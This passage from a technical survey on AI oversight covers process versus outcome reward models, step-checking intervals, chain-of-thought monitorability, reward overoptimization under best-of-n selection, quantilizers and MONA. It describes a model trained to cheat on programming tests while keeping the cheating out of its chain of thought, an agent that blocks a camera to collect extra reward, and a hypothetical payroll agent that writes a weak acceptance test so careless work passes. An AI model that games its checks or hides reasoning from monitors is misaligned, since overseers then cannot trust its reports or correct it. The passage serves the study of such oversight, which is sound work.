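Uesato and colleagues then let reward models choose among the 96 solutions. For the imitator, the share of chosen solutions with a wrong step fell to 4.4% with an outcome reward model and to 3.5% with a process reward model. The share was still 12.4% for the copy trained on answers. These figures are noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

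They also found, unexpectedly, that the outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They think the model learned to recognise sound steps because that is easier than working out the answer. When they rewarded the second copy with this model's score instead of the correctness of its answers, the share of solutions with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They doubt that this would carry over from arithmetic, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, to areas where bad behaviour improves the result. For example, manipulating a customer may raise the satisfaction rating.

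Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder competition problems, using models based on GPT-4. Their labellers supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions and each method chose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority vote for 69.6%.

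Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the gap might have had other causes. The team therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers, and process supervision still did better at every amount of data. It also did better on 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, scoring 72.9% against 63.8%. The team's explanation is that a step label shows where a long solution failed, while an outcome label shows only that it failed somewhere. They think Uesato and colleagues saw no such gap in final answers because that study had far fewer step labels.

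OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. The team never trained the generator against the reward model's scores, so the experiment left a large part of the safety question untested.

Both teams compared labels on single lines with labels on whole solutions, but neither varied the size of a step. The comparison favours checking units smaller than a whole solution but doesn't show how much smaller. Some errors go unnoticed even when the step is one line long. In a problem about swapping coloured balls, the process reward model accepted a line that counted 5 ways to make an exchange when there were 10. The line sounds sensible, and to see the mistake, a checker has to go back to the problem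 and notice that one player had two balls to choose from.

### Labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so later teams automated the labeling. In the most common method, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. The Qwen team at Alibaba initially tried this method and was disappointed. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from that team compared it with labels from a judge model that reads each step and with labels from people.

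| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answer picked from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines how often a checker locates the first wrong step in a flawed solution with how often it passes a flawless one. The two columns of results rank the three methods in opposite orders, so a team that looked only at the last column, as most teams did then, would have chosen the checker that was worst at finding errors. A majority vote scored 66.2% at picking answers, higher than all three methods.

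Completions can misjudge a step because they measure whether the solution can still succeed. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. These step scores also shouldn't be multiplied together. Suppose a solution has an even chance of success after each of its first two steps and is certain to succeed after its third. The product is 0.25, although the solution is sure to be right. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last of these scores.

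They also found that some process reward models had shifted toward scoring the final answer instead of the steps. In four open models, the lowest score fell on the last line, which is usually just the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution had a correct answer but a wrong step, every earlier open model found the wrong step in fewer than 40% of cases on average.

The remedy was to keep only the solutions for which the completion method and the judge model located the error in the same place, which discarded about 60% of the data. Reward models trained along these lines reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to check the steps, scored 87.9, the highest in this early 2025 comparison.

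### How much an outcome can teach

If outcome labels are so uninformative, a system trained on them should need vastly more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under a standard assumption it doesn't. They consider runs of $H$ steps in which each step has a true reward, but the trainer sees only the total. The trainer looks for step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then uses them as if somebody had labelled every step. For any way of behaving $\pi$ (a "policy"), the error in its estimated value is at most about

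$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

The important term, $C$, measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data. Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole runs, which gives far bigger factors, but the theorem shows that the smaller factor is enough. Suppose the recorded policy chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, while $\pi$ always takes the first. If a situation is just the step number, then $C=2$, but $\pi$'s complete run is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as it was under the recorded policy.

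This is less helpful for language models than it looks. When a model writes token by token, the situation includes all the text so far, so two runs almost never share a situation, and $C$ becomes as large as the factor for whole runs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for a common training method that works at the token level. Under the bound, the amount of data needed can also grow with the cube of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth but still substantial for a long job.

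The theorem concerns how much data a trainer needs, and it assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. Many safety problems arise when that assumption fails. If the payroll agent from the first section earns its reward when the salary totals match, then losing the leading zeros in the bank details doesn't lower its reward, and more runs won't change that. Fitted step rewards can also be wrong even when their totals are correct. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward for the first step and subtracting 0.1 from every reward for the second leaves all the totals unchanged. The fitted rewards can therefore be good enough to train on and still lead an audit to the wrong step.

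Jia and colleagues also prove that training on the chance of success after each step, which is roughly what the completion method estimates to produce automatic labels, can lead to a worse policy than training on the true reward. Training on how much each step changes that chance avoids this problem if the estimates are accurate.

### How often to call the checker

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats the interval between checks as something to tune. In its method, a generator writes partial solutions and a process reward model keeps the best few after every $g$ steps. The reward model checks every step when $g=1$ and only finished solutions when $g$ equals the length of a solution.

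In a simplified case, each step is correct with probability $p$, the checker never errs, and the generator rewrites whatever fails. To get $g$ correct steps, the generator has to write $g/p$ steps on average if the checker looks at each one, and $g/p^g$ if the checker looks only at the end. For three steps and $p=0.5$, that is 6 steps against 24. For $p=0.9$, it is 3.3 against 4.1, and writing the extra 0.8 of a step may well be worthwhile because checking only at the end takes fewer than half as many checks.

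The experiments followed this pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did best with a check every three steps. It solved about 88% of a standard problem set that way, compared with 87.5% when checked at every step, and used a quarter of the computation. A general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters did best with a check at every step. A model in between did best with a check every two steps, while checking every four hurt its performance. But on harder competition problems, all of them tended to do better with longer intervals, which the simple calculation wouldn't predict. Chen and colleagues guess that hard problems may benefit from wider exploration, or that the reward model may be less reliable on them.

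Chen and colleagues also found that frequent checks were often redundant. More than half the time, the reward model's score moved by less than 1% of its range over two steps. Judging half-finished reasoning may also add noise. Uesato and colleagues found possible evidence of this in 2022, when choosing among candidates after every step raised the rate of wrong answers by one to two percentage points compared with choosing among finished solutions. With plenty of computation available, Chen and colleagues got better results from a large checker used every two steps than from a small one used at every step.

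No single interval between checks is best, even for one narrow kind of task. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examines which interval gives the best chance of a correct solution for a given budget, problem difficulty and checker accuracy. However, all this work measures success by correct final answers, so it doesn't account for harm done before an error is caught. An error that goes unnoticed for two steps in a proof search wastes some computation, but if the payroll agent deletes the old table, a check two actions later is too late to prevent the deletion.

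Evidence on human checkers comes mostly from software, where one programmer reviews another's changes before they take effect. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) used an automatic classifier to sort 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects, and found that the share of comments useful to a change's author fell as the change touched more files. In an experiment reported in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) gave 50 people, mostly professional developers, one small and two larger changes with planted defects. The reviewers were significantly more effective on the small change.

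These findings support smaller units, but neither study compared reviewing a change whole with reviewing the same change in pieces, and big changes may be harder to review for reasons other than size. Baum and colleagues also found that people with more working memory were somewhat better at finding defects that depend on code in several places, but almost no better at finding other defects. Splitting a change might reduce the load on a reviewer's memory, but it might also put the code involved in such a defect into separate reviews.

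### Readable steps and steps that mattered

A checker can judge whether a line of reasoning is correct without knowing whether it influenced the answer. An auditor who wants to know why a system did something also needs to know whether the reasoning influenced the answer, and clear writing is weak evidence that it did.

The clarity of written reasoning is at least easy to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether the user could follow the text unaided) and coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output). They graded only reasoning that led to correct answers on hard questions, on the view that a model must have reasoned to get those right. Five models scored 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum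 on legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% on coverage.

The grader detected when the researchers scrambled text or deleted steps, so its high scores are informative. But Emmons and colleagues say the scores don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A clear, complete derivation can get full marks on both scales even if the model reached its answer another way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests legibility more practically, by measuring how well a weaker model can continue a partial chain of reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility, but they define and test it differently.

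Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, went after influence directly. They define the importance of a step $a$, given the text $s$ before it, as its advantage:

$$A(s,a)=\Pr(\text{same final answer}\mid s,a)-\Pr(\text{same final answer}\mid s).$$

One measure of a step is how much it changes the chance that the model reaches its own final answer. Jia and colleagues recommend this kind of measure for training. To estimate it, Du and colleagues had the model finish the solution 50 times from each point. At that rate, a 300-step chain takes about 15,000 completions, far too many for routine use.

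One of their examples comes from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both lines look like ordinary double-checking, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer. It exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

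A step counted as consequential if it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, with a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Other models then tried to pick out those steps from the text. Models that were only prompted did poorly. Specially trained models did better, but mostly on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. Random picking would give about 2%, and sampling noise capped the achievable figure for right answers at 72%.

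That asymmetry is a problem for auditing, since an overseer has the least reason to look further when a result looks correct. The finding is limited to solutions from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be necessary and still have no advantage. If a model is certain to evaluate part of a logical formula correctly, writing that part down changes no probabilities, yet the answer depends on it. So an overseer can't dismiss the other 98% of steps as unnecessary. But the result does undermine the habit of reading a chain of thought and pointing to the line that "explains" the answer.

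A checker may misjudge a model's reasoning even when the model writes down what influenced it. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted misleading hints in questions. In one case the model openly said that it was relying on a hint in the question's metadata, and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. False alarms were more common than misses like this. For one 14-billion-parameter model, they put the rate of alarms on answers that the hint hadn't changed at 54.7%, though they calculated this by multiplying two averages instead of counting cases.

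### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers might be able to train for this property. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with outputs $o_1,\dots,o_n$. Pair $i$ earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right],$$

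where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high when an output is much likelier after its own chain than after the others. If all the chains are interchangeable, it is zero. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, since it could otherwise earn the reward by inventing a private code. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to please or evade a particular one.

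The new training was tested as a way to repair models that had been deliberately damaged. Training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter chains of thought lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

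A harder case was a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and to keep the cheating out of its chain of thought. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% after it, so it still missed most of the cheating. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Simply rewarding longer chains raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement.

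Anwar and colleagues note that the training may lead the model to reveal what it was already doing, or to switch to different behaviour that is easier to describe. The reward also differs from what an auditor wants, because a chain that just states the coming answer carries a great deal of information about the output but gives no reason for it. However, the researchers found more consequential steps after training, which suggests that the models weren't only stating their answers early.

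### Proofs that a machine can check

All the checkers discussed so far make mistakes, which is why step size affects their accuracy. A proof checker such as Lean is the limiting case. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program tests every inference against fixed rules. If the program is sound, each valid inference passes with certainty, so a valid proof passes however long it is. An overseer can then accept a million-line proof as a single step, without reading it or knowing how the system found it.

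A person still has to confirm that the formal statement, including its definitions and assumptions, expresses what people meant. Suppose the company asks for a proof that every salary in the new payroll database is twelve times the monthly salary in the old one. The agent could supply a correct proof while the bank details are still missing their zeros, because the statement doesn't mention bank details.

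Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much the wording of a proved statement can matter. With its partner Theorem, the company had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result establishes that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided they run a single thread and their inputs don't exceed a set size. A user who summarised this as "the library is secure" would be claiming more than the checker verified, both because of those conditions and because the proof doesn't cover faults unrelated to memory. To learn these limits, the user has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof but may rest on definitions that take an expert to follow.

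## How much selection happens between two checks

A checker that misses one fault in a thousand works well when someone submits a single piece of work, but poorly when an agent drafts a thousand versions and submits the one that scores highest, because that version may well have a fault the checker misses. How far an overseer can trust a step therefore depends on how many candidates it was chosen from, as well as on the checker's accuracy on ordinary work.

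### Counting selection

The simplest form of selection is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a scorer picks the draft it rates highest from $n$ independent ones, as the reward models in the previous section did with finished solutions. Real agents compare options in less orderly ways, and training also selects, but the amount of selection in best-of-$n$ is easy to calculate.

Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a system with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

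$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that $y$ comes out after selection. The unit is the nat. If selection always returned an answer that the original model writes one time in 1,000, the divergence would be $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

For best-of-$n$, give each draft a percentile $v$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. All $n$ drafts fall below $v$ with probability $v^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nv^{n-1}$, while a single draft has density 1. The divergence is then

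$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\ln\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. For example, if the model can only answer "yes" or "no", each equally likely, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. The formula is close to exact when the drafts are long enough that the model almost never writes the same one twice.

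Beirami and colleagues also proved that the bounds sum across steps when an agent selects separately at each one, so choosing among $n$ candidates at each of $T$ steps gives at most $T$ times the divergence of one such choice.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and one in 1,000 candidate steps contains a fault that the scorer wrongly rates as excellent. A candidate with more of these faults then always beats one with fewer.

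| How the agent chooses | Steps drafted | Divergence, at most | Average faults in the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10 | 0 nats | 0.01 |
| Better of 2 candidates at each of 10 steps | 20 | 1.9 nats | 0.02 |
| Best of 1,024 whole plans | 10,240 | 5.9 nats | 1.0 |
| Best of 1,024 candidates at each of 10 steps | 10,240 | 59 nats | 6.4 |

The last two agents do the same amount of drafting, but the one that works in small steps does ten times as much selection. Reaching 59 nats with a single choice would take about $10^{26}$ whole plans. Small steps limit total optimization only if something also tightly limits the selection at each step. With three candidates per step, the ten-step agent reaches 4.3 nats, which is less than the agent that picks from 1,024 whole plans. With four, it reaches 6.4 nats, which is more. Selection adds up even faster in long jobs. If the payroll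 agent from the first section picked the better of two candidates for each of its 80 actions, it could accumulate 15 nats.

An overseer who receives only the winning step can't tell how many candidates it beat, so the scaffold has to record or cap that number. A safety filter doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that when a system discards unsafe answers and then picks the best of the rest, any unsafe answers the filter misses are still candidates, and selection can amplify them.

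### When the true score turns down

The table assumes a scorer with one simple flaw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens with real scorers. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then selected answers by a small model's score (the proxy) and tracked the large model's score (the true score).

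The true score rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The team chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

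As a rough illustration, suppose the true score peaks at 5.9 nats, the figure for one choice among 1,024 whole plans. If the same curve held for selection by steps, ten choices between two candidates would give 82% of the peak gain. Ten choices among 1,024 would leave the true score below its starting level by 3.7 times the peak gain. The last case is far beyond the tested range, and the curve might not apply to selection by steps at all. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and they warn against using it to compare optimization methods.

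One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which the proxy scored nearly four times as high as the sponge but the true scorer rated well below it. Results on single questions are erratic, though. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about potholes highest, and the true scorer rated it slightly above the sponge.

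Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score raises the expected true score by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the apparent gain. With equal variances, half the gain is real, and more selection still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to unusual answers, where what the proxy has learned stops being true. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then reward absurdly long ones.

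Larger reward models and more training data delayed the downturn. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but their quality peaked at almost the same divergence, so in this experiment the reward model determined how much selection was safe.

Replacing the scorer partway should help as well. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers split a distance $d$ of reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stretches and trained a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. The true score would end up higher by

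$$\beta\,d\ln k.$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from one stretch to the next and that the distances add. They didn't test it and expect it to fail for very short stretches. It also leaves losses from random noise untouched.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall on problems with known answers, so it isn't an artefact of using one model to judge another. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one. Even at 512 answers, this is only 5.2 nats of selection. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

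Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from the score. Accuracy at 512 answers rose to 81.1% on the mathematics and 11.0% on the harder tasks. On the harder tasks, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer doubled accuracy to 22.1%, so using the reward model's preferences made the results worse.

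The reinforcement learning formula also holds more widely than Gao and colleagues showed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used as the ground truth, the formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The average true score under best-of-$n$ can change direction more than once as $n$ grows, although Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that it does so at most once for any bounded true score. Suppose answers are good if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The draft with the highest proxy score is then good 40% of the time with a single draft, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99%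 with 5,000, so the average changes direction twice. The claim does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Khalaf and colleagues rely on the claim to search for the best $n$, and their search could stop at the wrong peak if this condition fails.

The biggest addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a scorer can support if it has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain from selection with divergence $K$ is at most

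$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect scorer has diminishing returns, because ten times the divergence allows only about three times the gain. With an imperfect one, divergence much beyond $\ln(pM)$ brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. The safe amount of selection therefore grows very slowly with data. Ten times as many comparisons buy another 2.3 nats.

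Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

By this rule, a scorer that learned only from comparisons of whole plans would need more than $10^{25}$ of them to support 59 nats. The theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, so a real reward model that generalises could need fewer. A scorer that learned from comparisons of single steps would need to support only 5.9 nats at a time, which is easier, but this helps only if good steps add up to a good plan.

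### Selecting block by block

Language models allow a direct test of step size because a program can stop them after any number of tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called blockwise decoding, in which the model writes $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each. A scorer picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If $M$ covers the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-$K$. At the other extreme, a related method adjusts the probability of each token.

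The scorer has to judge unfinished text, so Mudgal and colleagues trained it to predict the reward that the finished answer would receive if the original model wrote the rest:

$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\mid y_{1:t}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ is the text so far, and $r$ is the reward for the complete answer $y$.

The first experiment rewarded the model for writing longer replies, so the proxy and the true goal were the same. Choosing among 6 candidates for each block gave about the same length and divergence as choosing among 50 whole replies. This is expected, because six candidates at each of three blocks allow up to 2.9 nats of divergence, as does one choice among 50. The blockwise method needed about an eighth of the drafting, and a user would see the first words after one block instead of waiting for 50 complete replies.

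When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, blockwise selection clearly improved on the original model but never did as well as best-of-$K$ at the same divergence. Smaller blocks generally did worse than larger ones, up to the 32-token maximum tested. This is probably because the scorers trained for partial text were less accurate. On finished replies, they matched human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that scored only complete replies.

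On this evidence, smaller blocks therefore allow more selection per draft but improve quality less per nat. Comparing methods by number of candidates can hide this. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing among 4 candidates for every 16 tokens beat choosing among 16 whole replies of 256 tokens, judged by the lowest of several reward scores. Sixteen choices among 4 allow up to 10.2 nats, while one choice among 16 allows up to 1.8. The blockwise method may have won because it optimized much harder, which helps only while the scorer remains reliable. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

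### A cap on each choice

A designer can also build the limit into the way an agent chooses. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from high-scoring actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It starts from a distribution $\gamma$ of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and samples from the top share $q$ (the top tenth if $q=0.1$) in proportion to $\gamma$.

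No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the examples of $q=0.1$, which multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and $q=0.01$, which multiplies it by at most 100. This guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. Among all rules with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected score because it gives the best actions as much probability as the guarantee allows.

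The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes each step separately. The probability of a whole sequence is a product, so

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T)\le\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\gamma(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{q}=\frac{\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_T)}{q^T},$$

and the expected cost can rise by a factor of $(1/q)^T$. Ten steps with $q=0.1$ allow a factor of 10 billion. To keep the total factor at $B$, each step needs

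$$q=B^{-1/T}.$$

If total selection is limited to a factor of 10, an agent that makes a single choice can pick from the top 10% of its ordinary actions. An agent that takes ten steps can only narrow each choice to the top 79%, and the payroll agent, with 80 actions, can only narrow each to the top 97%, which excludes just the worst 3%. Selecting the top share $q$ uses $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so a total factor of 10 allows 2.3 nats for the whole job, regardless of the number of steps.

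Harm that depends on a combination of steps can reach the bound. Suppose the payroll agent sets ten switches, each of which people set either way with equal probability, and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations exposes the database to the internet. If the scorer gives the dangerous setting of every switch the higher score, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ chooses all ten dangerous settings. Each step only doubles the probability of one ordinary setting, but the risk of exposure rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. If the harms were separate and added up, like errors in ten unrelated payments, the same agent could at most double the expected total.

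Best-of-$n$ has a similar ceiling, since it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely. Choosing between two candidates at each of ten steps can therefore make a whole plan at most 1,024 times as likely, the same limit as choosing once among 1,024 whole plans. The actual increases can still be very different. In the example with ten switches, choosing between two candidates for each switch exposes the database in 5.6% of runs, while choosing once among 1,024 complete settings, with the dangerous one ranked highest, exposes it in 63%.

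Taylor's rule gives a stronger guarantee when the agent applies it once to complete plans, because the factor stays at $1/q$ however many steps the plan has. But the agent must then either commit to all its steps before it sees the result of the first, or choose among policies that specify what to do in each case. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that quantilizers handle poorly, along with those where ordinary actions tend to turn out extremely well or badly.

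The guarantee also depends on what people would have done. If administrators migrating a payroll database lose the bank details one time in 200, an agent with a total factor of 10 could lose them one time in 20.

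## Training a model one step at a time

Taylor's quantilizer limits how an agent chooses when it acts. But training has already selected the agent's habits by then, possibly because they lead to rewards many steps later. A method called MONA changes this by stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, which inspecting the work in smaller pieces doesn't do.

### How a late reward reaches an early step

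In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. The adjustment at step $i$ usually depends on the return, which adds up that step's reward and all the later ones:

$$G_i=r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T.$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Developers typically sample many runs, then make an action more likely if its return was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. If the payroll agent's only reward comes with the last of its 80 actions and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the first action is credited with 45% of that reward.

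*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studies this in a small grid world. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, the run continues and the agent can earn points for both boxes.

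Suppose the honest route takes 6 moves and the trick takes 16 (these counts are invented). The honest route returns $1-0.06=0.94$ and the trick returns $2-0.16=1.84$. An algorithm that works backwards from the end calculates an expected return of $2-0.10=1.90$ points once the camera is blocked and 10 moves remain, compared with less than 1 while the camera is unblocked. So training strongly favours the move that blocks the camera, even though that move earns $-0.01$, the same as a move in any other direction.

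Training this way can find plans that nobody understands. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. Such moves are welcome in Go because the rules define winning exactly. If the reward is flawed, a strategy nobody understands may be a discovery, or it may have led to a situation where the reward is wrong, and an overseer may not be able to tell which.

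### Hacks in one step and hacks in several

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the system takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. For example, a chatbot might earn good ratings by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In multi-step reward hacking, the system gets a high return from an undesired strategy that spans several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. Here, a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to.

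Suppose the company asks the payroll agent to write its own acceptance test before it copies the records, and rewards it for passing quickly. The agent writes a test that compares only the salary totals, then copies the bank details carelessly. Together these choices earn a high reward, but neither would help alone, because careless copying would fail a thorough test and a weak test gains nothing if the agent copies carefully.

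In a blog post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah base their case on two assumptions: single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences, and single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. A sequence gives the agent more options, including early actions that spoil the evaluation of later ones, and it can lead to situations unlike any that people have seen. A single action has less scope for harm, at least if designers keep the steps small, and the three expect a single-step hack to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiments don't test them, and the database example in the first section showed that one short command can do a great deal of damage.

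### The objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

while MONA looks for the one that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The approval term, $r^A$, replaces the sum over later steps. It is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The other term, $r^I$, is the reward the action earns immediately. In practice, a developer can split recorded runs into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a complete run.

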